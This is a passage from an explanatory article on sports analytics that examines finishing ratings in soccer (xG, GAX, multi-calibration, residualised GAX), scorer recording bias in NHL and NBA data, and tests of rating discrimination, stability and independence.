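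Real players may be even harder to tell apart. In Mahmudlu and colleagues' data from four leagues in 2015/16, the estimated spread of finishing skill was less than half of what they had given their invented players, although that estimate is very uncertain. They estimated that Olivier Giroud would have scored 0.05 fewer goals from Jamie Vardy's 110 shots, with a 95% interval from 4.0 fewer to 3.9 more. A club might reasonably act on a guess that is right four times out of five, but such a guess does not establish that one striker is the better finisher.

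### Shots that measure something else

Adding up all of a player's shots can also hide skill at one type of shot, as Davis and Robberechts show with real players. Paul Pogba took 242 open-play shots over five Premier League seasons, with a total xG of 20.85, and scored 17 goals. His GAX was therefore −3.85, which suggests a below-average finisher. Yet he scored more than expected from 25 to 35 yards, the range for which he was famous. A rating for long shots alone would have shown this skill, but he took too few of them in any single season for such a rating to mean much.

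Deflections complicate Riyad Mahrez's record. He scored 14.61 more goals than expected from 289 shots over the same five seasons, but his surplus falls to 9.03 without the 17 shots that deflected off another player. More than a third of the surplus therefore came from 6% of his shots. Only 2.3% of shots across all players take a deflection, so leaving them out would barely change league-wide figures, though it would change some players' ratings a great deal.

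Splitting the shots into categories makes each rating more relevant but also noisier. An analyst who checks headers, long shots, left-footed shots and so on may also find, for almost any player, a category in which he seems exceptional. This risk is smaller for Pogba than for most players, because his reputation for long shots was already a reason to check that category.

### When the average player is better than average

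GAX compares a player's finishing with a baseline that the xG model learned from past shots. Players who shoot often supply more of those shots. If they are also better finishers, the baseline is higher than the average player's true finishing skill.

Suppose ten players always shoot from the same spot. Nine ordinary players take 20 shots each and score 10% of them. A star takes 120 shots and scores 15%. Together they score 36 goals from 300 shots, so a model fitted to these data gives every shot an xG of 0.12. But if each player counted equally, the average conversion rate would be 0.105.

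| | Goals | GAX if each shot counts equally (xG 0.12) | GAX if each player counts equally (xG 0.105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 18 | +3.6 | +5.4 |
| Each ordinary player | 2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The star's own goals have raised the standard the star is measured against, so a third of the star's surplus has disappeared. Davis and Robberechts illustrate the same effect with an xG model trained only on Messi and Heung-Min Son, two excellent finishers, which would make Messi look ordinary. A model trained only on Gabriel Jesus and Darwin Núñez, who have tended to score less than their xG, would make Messi look even better than usual.

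To measure the effect, Davis and Robberechts trained a model on the 2015/16 shots, excluding Messi's, and calculated his GAX from a separate record of his career at Barcelona. They then added invented shots by strong finishers to the training data. When they added 4,000 shots from a finisher 25% better than average, making up about one in twelve shots in the enlarged set, Messi's GAX for the same Barcelona shots fell from 127.6 to 120.8.

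In another experiment they generated a million shots by players at four skill levels and varied the mix, raising the share taken by the best group, who were 20% better than average, from 5% to 20%. As expected, the GAX of excellent finishers fell. In the mix with the most strong finishers, the typical shot came from someone 4.75% better than the standard player. Training on that mix would lower a player's GAX by roughly 0.45 goals over 100 shots with a total xG of about 9.5. The standard deviation is about 3 goals, so luck affects a single season's GAX far more than the make-up of the training data does. Over a long career, luck partly averages out while the bias keeps adding up.

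Davis and Robberechts also say that poor finishers look better than they are. This can happen only if poor finishers take recognisably different shots, so that the model learns a low xG for those shots from their own misses. In the example above they look slightly worse, because a higher xG counts against everyone who shoots from that spot.

The 2015/16 data suggest that good finishers shoot more. Players with many shots per match converted a higher share of them than players with a medium number, who in turn did better than those with few. This held in each of five distance ranges, for both kicks and headers. But the comparison doesn't account for defenders or goalkeepers. Frequent shooters may also play for stronger teams that give them easier chances from the same distance, in which case some of their apparent skill is due to their teammates.

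Shooters sometimes make their own chances easier. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues describe a match in February 2025 in which Kylian Mbappé could have shot with a defender closing in, but dodged the defender first and then shot from a position worth about 0.5 xG. The dodge raised his xG, and so raised the standard his finishing was judged against.

### Multi-calibration

Davis and Robberechts propose a remedy called *multi-calibration*, which comes from research on discrimination by algorithms. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. The bank's model could give every member of a poor community the same low probability, equal to the community's average. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfairly low for its creditworthy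 members. Multi-calibration requires predictions to be calibrated within many groups at once, including overlapping and smaller ones.

For expected goals, the procedure works like this:

1. Sort the players into groups. Davis and Robberechts used three levels of shot volume (below 0.875 shots per 90 minutes, above 2.526, and in between) and three positions (defender, midfielder and attacker), which makes nine groups.
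2. Sort each group's shots by predicted xG into ten ranges, such as 0.079 to 0.12. This produces 90 cells.
3. In each cell, compare the average prediction with the share of shots that went in.
4. Where the two differ by more than a set tolerance, here 0.01, move the predictions in that cell towards the observed share.
5. Check again, because the corrected shots may now belong to a different range. Stop when every cell is within the tolerance or after 100 rounds.

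Suppose low-volume defenders have taken 200 shots with an average xG of 0.10 and scored 14 goals, where the model predicted 20. The correction lowers these predictions to 0.07, which moves the shots into the range from 0.052 to 0.079. The next round then checks that cell with these shots included. To value new shots, the analyst applies the same corrections in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains.

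Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind finishes in a limited number of rounds and barely reduces accuracy. They also note that it does not remove unfairness already present in the data. A fixed tolerance is also looser for unlikely events. An error of 0.01 is 2% of an xG of 0.5 but a third of an xG of 0.03. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, warn that this can leave groups with low base rates with larger percentage errors. The cells can also end up with very few shots. If 43,110 shots were spread evenly across the 90 cells, each would have about 480 shots and fewer than 50 goals, and defenders' close-range chances must be much scarcer than that.

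With nine calibrated groups, Davis and Robberechts could value the same shot nine times, each time as if a typical member of a different group had taken it. They did this for 1,862 open-play shots by Messi, from which he scored 375 goals. They also averaged the nine values, weighting each group by its number of players so that frequent shooters no longer counted for more.

| Messi compared with | xG | GAX |
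|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 247.43 | +127.57 |
| Weighted average player | 225.01 | +149.99 |
| High-volume attackers | 274.3 | +100.7 |

Messi's GAX is 22 goals higher against the weighted average player than the standard model suggests, an increase of nearly 18%. Luck would typically shift a total based on this many shots by less than 15 goals, so the choice of baseline matters here. Even high-volume attackers, the most demanding comparison of the three, would have scored about 100 fewer goals than he did. No single figure is the correct one, because each uses a different baseline, and with multi-calibration the analyst has to specify which "average player" is meant.

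The table also suggests that the first simulation may have set the upper limit of finishing skill too low. Davis and Robberechts took a limit of 25% more goals than expected from ESPN, but Messi scored 52% more than the standard model predicted. A finisher that far above average would stand out sooner than their simulated finishers did.

For most players the correction changes little. Davis and Robberechts applied both models to the 63 players who scored at least five goals in the 2015/16 Premier League. Fifty of them beat the standard xG, by an average of 16.7%, and 51 beat the multi-calibrated xG, by an average of 20.0%. Sergio Agüero's GAX rose from 6.49 to 6.90 and Mahrez's from 6.03 to 6.35, but the ranking hardly changed, and the top nine players stayed in the same order. A club that only wants to know who finished best could have used the biased model almost as well. The error matters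 more when someone reads GAX as a number of goals, for example to decide what a striker is worth.

Changing the model's inputs had a much larger effect. StatsBomb, the company that supplied the data, has its own xG model with more information about each shot. Vardy's GAX was 4.74 in the standard model, the fourth highest in the league. With StatsBomb's xG it was 1.45, 24th among the 25 players at the top of the standard list. His chances were apparently easier than would be expected from their location. An analyst would do well to check that the model has enough information about each shot before correcting for who took it.

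### Residualised GAX

Bajons and Kook reply to these criticisms with a different correction. Instead of dividing players into groups, they estimate how likely each player was to be the one shooting. Their *residualised GAX*, or rGAX, is

rGAX = Σ (Gᵢ − xGᵢ) × (Xᵢ − fᵢ)

The sum runs over every shot in the data, including those of other players. Gᵢ and xGᵢ mean the same as in the GAX formula. Xᵢ is 1 if the player being rated took the shot and 0 otherwise. The new term, fᵢ, is the probability that this player would be the shooter, as predicted by a second regression with the same inputs as the xG model, such as distance and angle. Without fᵢ, the formula reduces to ordinary GAX.

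Suppose a shot has an xG of 0.20 and an fᵢ of 0.05. If the player takes it and scores, rGAX rises by 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If another player takes it and scores, rGAX falls by 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Goals that others score from positions where a player often shoots therefore count slightly against that player, because they are evidence that such shots are easier than the xG model estimated.

The ten players who shoot from one spot show why this makes the rating more stable. The star takes 120 of the 300 shots, so fᵢ is 0.4 throughout. Now suppose that the analyst borrows an xG model trained on other players, which may set the value of each shot too low or too high:

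| xG of each shot | Star's GAX | Star's rGAX |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +6.0 | +3.6 |
| 0.12 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.0 | +3.6 |

When xG is too low, everybody scores more than expected, and the second factor subtracts the star's share of that general surplus. When xG is too high, everybody scores less than expected, and the factor adds back the star's share of the shortfall. In this simple case the error cancels completely, but the stable answer is 3.6, whereas counting each player equally gave 5.4. Residualising protects a rating from a poorly chosen xG model, but it does not reduce the weight of frequent shooters in the comparison.

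The main purpose of rGAX is to supply a margin of error. Bajons and Kook describe a player's skill by a number β in the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × X + g(circumstances)

where g can be any function, however complicated. They prove that if this equation holds, rGAX is zero on average exactly when β is zero, and otherwise has the same sign. With flexible machine-learning models, ordinary GAX offers no reliable way to calculate a margin of error. For rGAX the usual statistical tests work as long as the errors of the two regressions, multiplied together, shrink fast enough as the data grow. One regression can be fairly inaccurate if the other is good.

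To test stability, Bajons and Kook combined the 2015/16 shots with the record of Messi's career, which includes 2,499 of his shots. They trained one xG model on all the data, another on the 2015/16 season alone and a third only on shots by players who took at most 30. They then rated 136 players with each model. Training on infrequent shooters raised GAX across the board, as Davis and Robberechts would predict, while rGAX changed much less. The test shows that rGAX is more stable than GAX, but not that it is more accurate, because nobody knows these players' true skill.

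The two ratings are almost interchangeable in an ordinary season. Bajons and Kook found a nearly perfect correlation between them across 728 players in 2015/16. This is expected because each player takes a tiny fraction of all shots, so fᵢ is usually close to zero. A club that switched to rGAX would get much the same ranking, but would also learn how uncertain each player's place was.

That uncertainty is large enough that neither Messi nor Cristiano Ronaldo had an rGAX significantly above zero at the 5% level, though both ranked in the top 60. Bajons and Kook note that Messi scored few goals that season by his standards. Judging by the simulations, another, simpler explanation may be that one season is rarely enough to demonstrate anyone's skill, so the lack of significance doesn't show that either player is an average finisher.

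The ten players with the highest rGAX reached significance, but if all 728 players had been equally good, about 36 would have passed a 5% test by luck, and the top ten would have been among them. Bajons and Kook did not adjust their intervals for the number of players, though they recommend doing so before a club acts on such results. The tests also treat shots as independent, but rebounds are not. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues describe an Orlando City attack in which four shots in four seconds had a total xG of 1.63, although the attack could produce only one goal.

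Finally, the second regression has to suit the data. When Bajons and Kook replaced it with a cruder version, every player's rGAX moved towards zero. A more aggressive version produced some extreme values. Most players whose ratings were significant under one version remained significant under the others.

### Assumptions built into the invented players

A simulated player has only the kind of skill that the researcher programmed. Davis and Robberechts raise every scoring probability by the same percentage, which cannot be right for the easiest chances, because a 25% improvement on an xG of 0.85 gives a probability above 1. They also define skill in two different ways. In the simulations, a finisher who is 10% better converts a chance worth 0.30 about 33% of the time, but in their description of how an ideal xG model should behave, the same player converts it 40% of the time. If real skill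 means being much better at a few kinds of shot, as may be true of Pogba given his record, a rating could pass the simulated test and still be wrong about him.

A simulation of basketball has a similar problem. *Bayesian inferences on uncertain ranks and orderings* (2019) generates artificial results for NBA line-ups by assuming that a line-up's ability is the sum of its players' abilities. A rating that also adds up players' abilities will do well on such data, whether or not real line-ups work that way.

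Simulated players also shoot from positions drawn from a fixed map, regardless of how well they have been finishing or what anyone thinks of their numbers. A real forward who knows that his club looks at GAX can leave the difficult shots to someone else. Mahmudlu and colleagues make the related point about their own comparisons that putting Giroud in Vardy's place would change the runs, the passes and the defending, and so the chances themselves.

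## Audits: errors in the recorded events that the models learn from

A model fitted to past games learns from people's records of them. For most of the seasons that public hockey models cover, scorers in each NHL arena estimated the position of every shot by eye, and the league published the estimates through its Real Time Scoring System. In the NBA, the home team hires the scorekeepers who decide whether a pass counts as an assist. These people make mistakes, as do the people whose preferences train reward models. Random mistakes partly cancel out over a season, but a consistent error at one arena does not, because the home team plays half its games there.

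### Shots logged too close to the net

In 2007 Alan Ryder issued a "Product Recall" notice for his own measure of shot quality, as Lyons recounts, because he suspected that scorers in some arenas recorded shots as longer or shorter than they were. Distance was the most important input to his model. He called the bias "brutal" at Madison Square Garden, home of the New York Rangers, and "clearly non-trivial elsewhere". He kept the measure but urged users to adjust it with figures from road games.

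A writer for Arctic Ice Hockey then compared about 30 goals on video with the official record. In October 2008 Nikolai Zherdev of the Rangers scored at Madison Square Garden from about 36 feet, but the official scorers recorded the shot at 22 feet. The errors followed no fixed pattern, but every game the writer watched had at least one goal recorded in clearly the wrong place.

The hockey blogger Meghan checked whether some arenas' figures look odd because the home team really does shoot from unusual places, using unblocked shots from the 2015 to 2019 seasons. The most common recorded position, ten feet in front of the goal line, accounted for 2.1% of shots in Toronto and 3.7% in Pittsburgh. The differences were much smaller when Meghan grouped the shots by visiting team, so that each group came from many arenas, which means that most of the variation came from the arenas' scorers.

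### Matching home and road distances

Schuckers and Curro, in *Total Hockey Rating (THoR)*, proposed a correction that has since been built into free software such as piwheels' *NHLArenaAdjuster* (2021). It compares the distances recorded in a team's home games with those from its road games, which are recorded by many crews whose habits tend to average out. The analyst sorts both sets from shortest to longest and replaces each home distance with the road distance at the same rank.

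Suppose that a team's home and road games each have five typical shots, and that a simple model estimates the probability p that a shot scores using log(p / (1 − p)) = −1 − 0.05 × distance in feet. All the numbers are invented.

| Rank | Distance recorded at home | Road distance at the same rank | xG as recorded | xG after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
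| 3 | 20 | 28 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 30 | 38 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | | | **0.58** | **0.45** |

Over 500 such shots, the recorded distances give about 58 expected goals and the corrected ones about 45. A goaltender who conceded 50 goals would look eight goals better than expected before the correction and five worse after it. The shooters' ratings would change equally in the opposite direction.

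The method works only if the shots in a team's home and road games really come from similar distances. If a team attacks more boldly at home, the correction removes a real difference. It also corrects the overall pattern without identifying individual mistakes, so a shot correctly logged at 14 feet moves to 20 along with the others. cofstats' *Preliminary Analysis of Error in NHL's RTSS Data* (2015) gives a rough idea of how much error can remain after adjustment. It took positions that a statistics website had already adjusted and graded them by eye against video. Of 32 goals in six arenas, 17 were in the right place and seven were badly wrong. At Madison Square Garden, six of 24 were right and nine were badly wrong. The samples are small, and the grader knew which arena each goal came from.

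Correcting the positions can change what analysts believe about a team. Executives of the Toronto Maple Leafs claimed that their players pushed opponents' shots to the outside, where goals are rarer. Andrew C. Thomas, in Chance's *Pucksberry*, tested the claim with a related correction. He moved some of the shots recorded in each zone to a neighbouring zone, until each type of shot came from each zone equally often at home and away. The corrected data showed a large concentration of shots close to Toronto's net that was missing from the original records. Thomas suggests that biased data may have supported the executives' claim. His correction would also have hidden a style that Toronto used only at home, but a team that habitually defends this way should also do so on the road.

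### Miscounted events

Scorers also disagree about how many events took place. Schuckers and Macdonald (2014), in *Accounting for Rink Effects in the National Hockey League's Real Time Scoring*, studied six seasons of five-on-five play. For each arena they estimated a multiplier, the ratio of the events recorded there to the number that an average crew would have recorded, given the teams, the score and home advantage. These are the extremes among the arenas with lasting effects:

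| Event | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Giveaways | Columbus, 0.14 | Edmonton, 2.17 |
| Blocked shots | New Jersey, 0.54 | Montreal, 1.27 |
| Missed shots | Chicago, 0.56 | Toronto, 1.25 |
| Shots on goal | St. Louis, 0.96 | Florida, 1.03 |

To correct a count, the analyst divides it by the multiplier, so a blocked shot in New Jersey counts as 1 / 0.54, or 1.85 blocks. With this adjustment, François Beauchemin of Anaheim rose from tenth to first in the league for blocked shots in 2012–13. Such totals can affect a player's pay, because players and clubs may cite them in salary arbitration.

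Corsi percentages, by contrast, hardly moved. Toronto's share of shot attempts in 2012–13 went from 44.08% to 43.98%, although its crew counted about 12% more attempts than average. The same crew counts for both teams, so a high count raises both teams' totals and has little effect on the ratio. Ratings that add up credit for individual actions lack this protection, because a player gets no credit for a takeaway that nobody records.

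Goaltenders' save percentages depend on shots on goal, which scorers count fairly consistently. A simulation on Arctic Ice Hockey suggests that even larger miscounts would make little difference over a season. The simulated goaltender had a true save percentage of .920 and faced 1,500 shots, 750 of them at home, where the scorer missed or added 5% or 10% of shots. With correct counts, the recorded save percentage was between .907 and .934 in about 95% of seasons. When the scorer missed 10% of home shots, it was still within that range in 91.5% of seasons.

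The same results show a bias. The number of seasons below the range tripled, from 1,304 to 3,923 out of 50,000. When the scorer misses 75 shots, the goaltender's expected save percentage falls from .920 to about .916. That drop of .004 is a little over half the standard deviation of .007 that luck produces in one season. Over five seasons at the same arena, the standard deviation falls to about .003, but the bias stays at .004. A club that judges a goaltender on a long record therefore has more reason to worry about the scorer than a club that looks at one season.

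According to Objective NHL (2009), the New Jersey Devils allowed the least dangerous shots in the league from 2002–03 to 2006–07. Their save percentage reflected this on the road but not at home, a gap that Objective NHL attributes at least partly to recording bias. Schuckers and Macdonald found no lasting bias in New Jersey's counts of shots on goal in later seasons, so the problem may have gone away.

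The simulation tested only the number of shots and did not include shot locations or expected goals, so it does not show that distance-based ratings are reliable. In the invented example above, the goaltender's rating changed by 13 goals even though every shot was counted correctly.

### When the whole league's records change

Comparing home and road games cannot reveal an error that every arena shares. In October 2019, a fault in the NHL's system recorded shots from the crease, the area directly in front of the goal, as several feet farther out. Pension Plan Puppets (2019) reports that the analysts who publish as Evolving Wild noticed the fault because their model should have given the season's best chances about a 70% probability of scoring, but none had reached much more than 40%. Toronto had 55% of shot attempts but poor expected goals, and writers had already begun to attribute this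 to mistakes by its forwards. The league fixed the fault within days of its discovery.

A slower change has been harder to explain. Hockey Analysis reports in *Are changes in NHL Shot Data Tracking …* that the share of five-on-five shot attempts that were on goal fell from 55.2% in 2021–22 to 46.6% in 2024–25. Over the same period, the share of unblocked shots from the crease that missed the net doubled from 10.5% to 21.1%. Elsewhere on the ice, it rose from 25–29% to 32–36%.

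Part of the fall in shots on goal comes from a change in how the league logs blocks. In 2023–24 it began to record shots that hit the shooter's own teammates, which adds attempts that never reach the goal. The change cannot explain the rise in misses, because the miss rates exclude blocked shots.

One explanation for the misses is that some shots are being reclassified. Goaltenders often stop pucks that would have gone wide. Scorers used to count many of these stops as saves, but the league's cameras and sensors can now establish where the puck was heading. Hockey Analysis considers this the likelier cause, since shooters are unlikely to become twice as bad from a few feet away within three years. The main difficulty is that tracking data go back to 2021–22, so a new method should have produced a sudden jump in misses, unless the league spent a couple of seasons refining it.

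The other explanation is that players changed their tactics. Defenders who block more shots force attackers to aim around them, and some of those shots miss. Daily Faceoff (2025) reports that teams no longer take long shots that the goaltender can see. In three-on-three overtime, shots per 60 minutes fell from 38.2 in 2021–22 to 31.2 in the first weeks of 2025–26, while goals rose from 6.07 to 6.65. Reclassification can remove shots from the record but cannot add goals, so play must have changed, at least in overtime.

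Reports from 2025–26 support both explanations. OilersNation reports that the league now reviews every shot to make sure that a stop on a puck going wide does not count as a save, which is evidence of reclassification. But it does not say how much of the change since 2021–22 came from this review. The crease figures mostly suggest reclassification, and the overtime figures suggest that tactics changed too.

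The effect of recording errors on a model depends on which shots it learns from. Suppose players take 100 unblocked shots from the crease and score 15 goals. If scorers record 10 misses, 90 shots were on goal and 16.7% of them went in. If scorers record 21 misses for the same play, 79 were on goal and 19.0% went in. A model of shots on goal would learn a different scoring rate in each case, while a model of all unblocked shots gives 15% either way. Goaltenders' save percentages have the same weakness because they count only shots on goal. TSN's *NHL save percentages hit lowest level in 30 years* compares two goaltenders who both stopped 90.8% of shots. Jonathan Bernier was worse than a replacement-level goaltender in 2015–16, while Ilya Sorokin was 54 goals better than one in 2025–26.

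A soccer club can create a similar break in its own records by changing data supplier. Two suppliers may record the same shot in different places or disagree about which defenders were in the way. Their models may also differ, and two models can give different values for the same shots, as Davis and Robberechts found for Jamie Vardy. If a club compares one striker's xG from one supplier with another striker's from a second, the difference may therefore come from the suppliers rather than the players.

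### Assists, blocks and steals

Basketball scorekeepers rarely disagree about points, but they have wide discretion over assists and blocks. In college games, home teams record 15.1% more assists and 18.8% more blocks than visitors, according to *Home Sweet Home* (2019). For other statistics, the home advantage is between 0.9% and 7.9%. Home teams do play better, but that alone should not make the gaps so much larger in the two categories where scorekeepers have the most discretion.

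*Adjusting for Scorekeeper Bias in NBA Box Scores* (van Bommel and Bornn, 2016) used camera data to separate the scorekeeper's influence on recorded assists from that of the play itself. The data covered 82,493 passes from the 2015–16 season that led to a basket within seven seconds. Scorekeepers had recorded about two-thirds of them as assists. A logistic regression predicted whether a pass was recorded as an assist from the circumstances, such as how long the shooter held the ball and how far he dribbled, and from the players, the teams and the scorekeeper. It had one term for how generous a scorekeeper was to both teams and another for how much he or she favoured the home team.

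The circumstances of each pass explained most of the scorekeepers' decisions. The full model misclassified 6.6% of passes, and leaving out the scorekeepers raised this only to 7.0%. But small tendencies add up over a game. Teams averaged 22 assists per game, and compared with an average scorekeeper, Utah's gave the home team 3.4 fewer and New Orleans' gave its team 2.3 more. Scorekeepers' generosity was also stable, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 between seasons, whereas the estimated effects of the teams themselves hardly persisted. Seven of the ten players who gained most from the adjustment played for Utah. Gordon Hayward, for example, gained 28 assists and moved from 46th to 36th in the league.

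The adjusted totals are open to dispute because van Bommel and Bornn also removed the effects of the passer's identity and position. Chris Paul lost 35 of his 729 assists, about 16 of them because of a term for Paul himself. Scorekeepers may have credited him with doubtful assists because of his reputation, or he may have passed better in ways that the cameras did not capture. If he did pass better, the adjustment removed credit he deserved. Models such as expected possession value avoid this problem because they use the players' positions and do not need anyone to decide what counts as an assist.

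Scorekeepers sometimes seem to aim for a particular number. Temple University's *Do NBA scorekeepers pad stats?* describes research by George Diemer and colleagues on each team's top two rebounders from 2000–01 to 2017–18. Home scorekeepers tended to push home players who were close to ten rebounds into double figures, but did not do this for visiting players.

Inflated statistics may have helped to decide an award. In 1987–88 Michael Jordan led the NBA with 259 steals and won Defensive Player of the Year. Tom Haberstroh reported in a 2024 investigation for Yahoo Sports that 165 of the steals came at home and 94 on the road. He and Reinis Lācis, a Latvian basketball executive, separately watched recordings of six of Jordan's home games. Each counted 12 steals by Jordan, but the official record gave him 28. The record credited Chicago's players with 59 steals in those games, although their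 opponents lost the ball in open play only 41 times.

Lācis had looked for recordings of Jordan's big defensive nights, where errors in his favour are most likely, so they were not a random sample. It is also unclear whether correct figures would have changed the vote. Jordan received 37 votes and the runner-up nine, and one voter told Haberstroh that he chose Jordan partly to make up for not voting him Most Valuable Player. But Jordan himself said that leading the league in steals "certainly helped".

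This kind of bias has nearly disappeared from the NBA. In the 1980s, home teams recorded about 800 more blocks and 450 more steals a year than visitors. In 2023–24, they recorded 135 more blocks and 13 more steals. The league has checked statistics during games since 2018–19, but the gap began shrinking before then, so the checks cannot be the only reason.

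## Tests on past seasons: do the ratings repeat, predict and agree?

Accurate records do not guarantee a useful rating. A club signing a striker needs a rating that separates good finishers from ordinary ones and will still describe the player next year. The rating should also add information to the ratings the club already has and be somewhat related to goals and wins. Researchers can check all of this using past seasons.

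Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, define three measures for this purpose, each running from 0 to 1: discrimination, stability and independence. A player's figure for a season contains luck as well as skill. To estimate the luck, the researchers draw games at random from a team's season, allowing repeats, recalculate each player's figure from those games, and see how much it varies over many draws.

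*Discrimination* is the share of the differences between players in one season that luck does not explain:

discrimination = 1 − (average variance from luck / variance between players in one season)

*Stability* shows how little a player's figure changes from year to year, once luck is taken out:

stability = 1 − (variance of a player's figure between seasons − luck) / (variance of all figures in all seasons − luck)

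*Independence* is the share of a rating's variance that other ratings cannot predict:

independence = 1 − R²

Here R² is the share of the variance in one rating that a regression on the other ratings explains, after Franks and colleagues convert all the ratings to a common bell-curve scale.

Take an invented league in which three-point percentages have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and so a variance of 16. Each player attempts 240 three-pointers and makes about 36% of them. Luck alone then produces a variance of 0.36 × 0.64 / 240, or 9.6 in squared percentage points. Suppose the rest divides as follows:

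| Source of the differences | Variance |
|---|---|
| Luck | 9.6 |
| Changes in players' true level from year to year | 1.6 |
| Lasting differences between players | 4.8 |
| **Total** | **16.0** |

Discrimination is (1.6 + 4.8) / 16, or 0.40. Stability is 4.8 / (1.6 + 4.8), or 0.75. The correlation between one season's percentages and the next, which is what most studies report, would be 4.8 / 16, or 0.30. This correlation is the product of discrimination and stability, so a low value does not by itself show that players' ability changes from season to season. In this league the correlation is low mainly because of luck.

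Franks and colleagues applied the measures to 70 NBA and 40 NHL statistics, using data from 2000 onwards. Actual three-point percentage was the least discriminating and least stable of the NBA statistics, and luck accounted for more than half of the differences between players in a season. Free-throw percentage discriminated poorly within a season but was very stable, probably because neither age nor teammates affect it much. Rebounds, blocks and assists did well on both measures, but largely because they vary by position. Rebounds and blocks discriminate less among centres alone, so a club choosing between two centres would need the figures for that group.

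The right measure also depends on the decision. Voters for an end-of-season award want to know who contributed to the team's wins and may not care whether the player was lucky, but a club about to sign the player should care a great deal.

A rating can pass all three tests and still be useless. Franks and colleagues give the example of the postal code of a player's birthplace, which differs between players, never changes and is unrelated to any other statistic. They therefore suggest a fourth criterion, relevance, which could be how well a rating predicts wins or some other result that matters.

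### Finishing and shot creation in soccer

Players' goals above expectation (GAX) repeat poorly. The correlation between Premier League seasons is about 0.12. Baron, Sandholtz and colleagues (2023), in *Miss It Like Messi*, compared the first and second halves of the same season, using 77,315 shots from six leagues below the very top level, and found a correlation of 0.035. Among players with at least 40 shots in the season it was −0.025, so a good first half did not predict a good second half.

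These results are also roughly what one would expect if finishing skill were real and permanent. Suppose players' true skill has a standard deviation of 10%. Over 100 shots with a total xG of 9.5, skill then produces a standard deviation of 0.95 goals, while luck produces about 2.8, going by the simulations of Davis and Robberechts. The expected correlation between two such seasons is

0.95² / (0.95² + 2.8²) ≈ 0.10

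With 20 shots in each half-season it falls to about 0.02. The tests therefore show that GAX is a poor guide to a player's next few months, but they can't show whether some players really finish better. As another check, Bajons and Kook propose calculating margins of error for each season and seeing whether the same players stand out repeatedly, but they had too few seasons to try it.

Baron and colleagues tried to get more information out of each shot. Between 57% and 65% of shots miss the target, and a rating based on goals treats a shot that grazes the post like one that lands in the stands. Their model groups the points where shots cross the goal line into overlapping clusters, each with its own probability of producing a goal. A near miss beside the top corner probably belongs to a cluster that includes many goals, so it earns some credit. A player's average credit per shot has a correlation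 of 0.162 between half-seasons, or 0.232 for players with at least 40 shots.

That is a clear improvement in repeatability. But the rating uses only where the ball ended up and does not subtract the difficulty of the chance, so players who keep shooting from the same comfortable positions may keep getting similar ratings. The rating's correlation with GAX in the following half-season was also very low, at 0.074 across all players and 0.037 for the frequent shooters, although GAX itself was a worse predictor.

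Getting shots is much more repeatable than finishing them. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used tracking data to estimate, at each moment of an attack, the probability that a shot would follow within a second. They compared each player's shots with the number the model predicted. In 2022–23, for instance, Marcus Rashford took 103 shots when the model predicted 54.4. Players' surpluses had a correlation of 0.63 between seasons, five times the figure for GAX.

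Part of this must come from players' roles. The ten highest surpluses all belonged to attacking players, and the ten lowest to defenders and midfielders such as Bernardo Silva, who took 27 shots against an expected 43.1 in 2024–25. A midfielder whose coach wants him to pass will show a deficit every year. A club looking for a striker would find the correlation among strikers alone more useful, and Franks and colleagues make the same recommendation for NBA centres.

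Pipping-Gamón and colleagues also tested the idea on teams. They multiplied the probability of a shot by its xG, which gives a team credit for a cross that a forward narrowly fails to reach:

xG+ = P(shot within a second) × P(goal if there is a shot)

To value a whole possession, they calculated the probability of at least one goal, 1 − Π(1 − xG+), so that a scramble with four rebounds can't be worth more than one goal. They then predicted the goals in each of 114 rounds of matches from the other 113. The mean squared error was 2.84 with xG+, 2% lower than the 2.90 with ordinary xG. If the two were equally accurate, there would be a less than 2% chance of xG+ having the lower error in at least as many rounds as it did.

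The source of the gain is less certain. xG+ counts no more than one goal per possession. With the same limit, ordinary xG did at least as well as xG+ in a second check on a fixed set of rounds, but the limit had made xG slightly worse in the main test. The main test also used later rounds to predict earlier ones, which is legitimate for comparing models but easier than forecasting.

### When ratings agree

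*Expected threat*, or xT, is a common alternative to VAEP for rating passes and dribbles. In its usual form, an analyst divides the pitch into a grid, estimates the chance of a goal when a team has the ball in each cell, and credits players for moving the ball to a better cell. A pass from a cell worth 0.02 to one worth 0.05 earns 0.03, whether it starts a counter-attack against a scattered defence or goes sideways in front of a settled one. VAEP can distinguish these cases because its inputs include the preceding actions, and it also accounts for the risk of conceding.

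If xT and VAEP rank a midfielder differently, both calculations may still be free of mistakes. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues point out that errors in xG spread to other ratings that use it, and two ratings with the same flaw can agree because of it. A plus-minus rating is a better cross-check on VAEP because it is based on the score and doesn't use data on who passed to whom. If it also favours the midfielder, that agreement is stronger evidence because the two ratings have less in common. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong, since the midfielder may make good runs off the ball, which only the plus-minus rating reflects.

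Independence measures how much a statistic overlaps with the others. Franks and colleagues examined five NBA statistics that analysts use to rate a player overall, among them points, win shares and box plus-minus. A single underlying quantity accounted for about 75% of their variation. Consulting all five therefore gives much less information than five independent ratings would, particularly as they draw on the same box scores. Defensive statistics overlap less. All the other NBA statistics together explained only 60% of the variation in steals, and the other NHL statistics explained just 27% of the variation in takeaways. Some of the unexplained variation in takeaways may come from the scorers, who disagree widely about what counts as one.

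### Goals or shots in hockey

Hockey analysts have long argued over whether to judge teams by goals or by shot attempts. Goals decide games, but a typical NHL game has only five or six of them, far fewer than its shot attempts.

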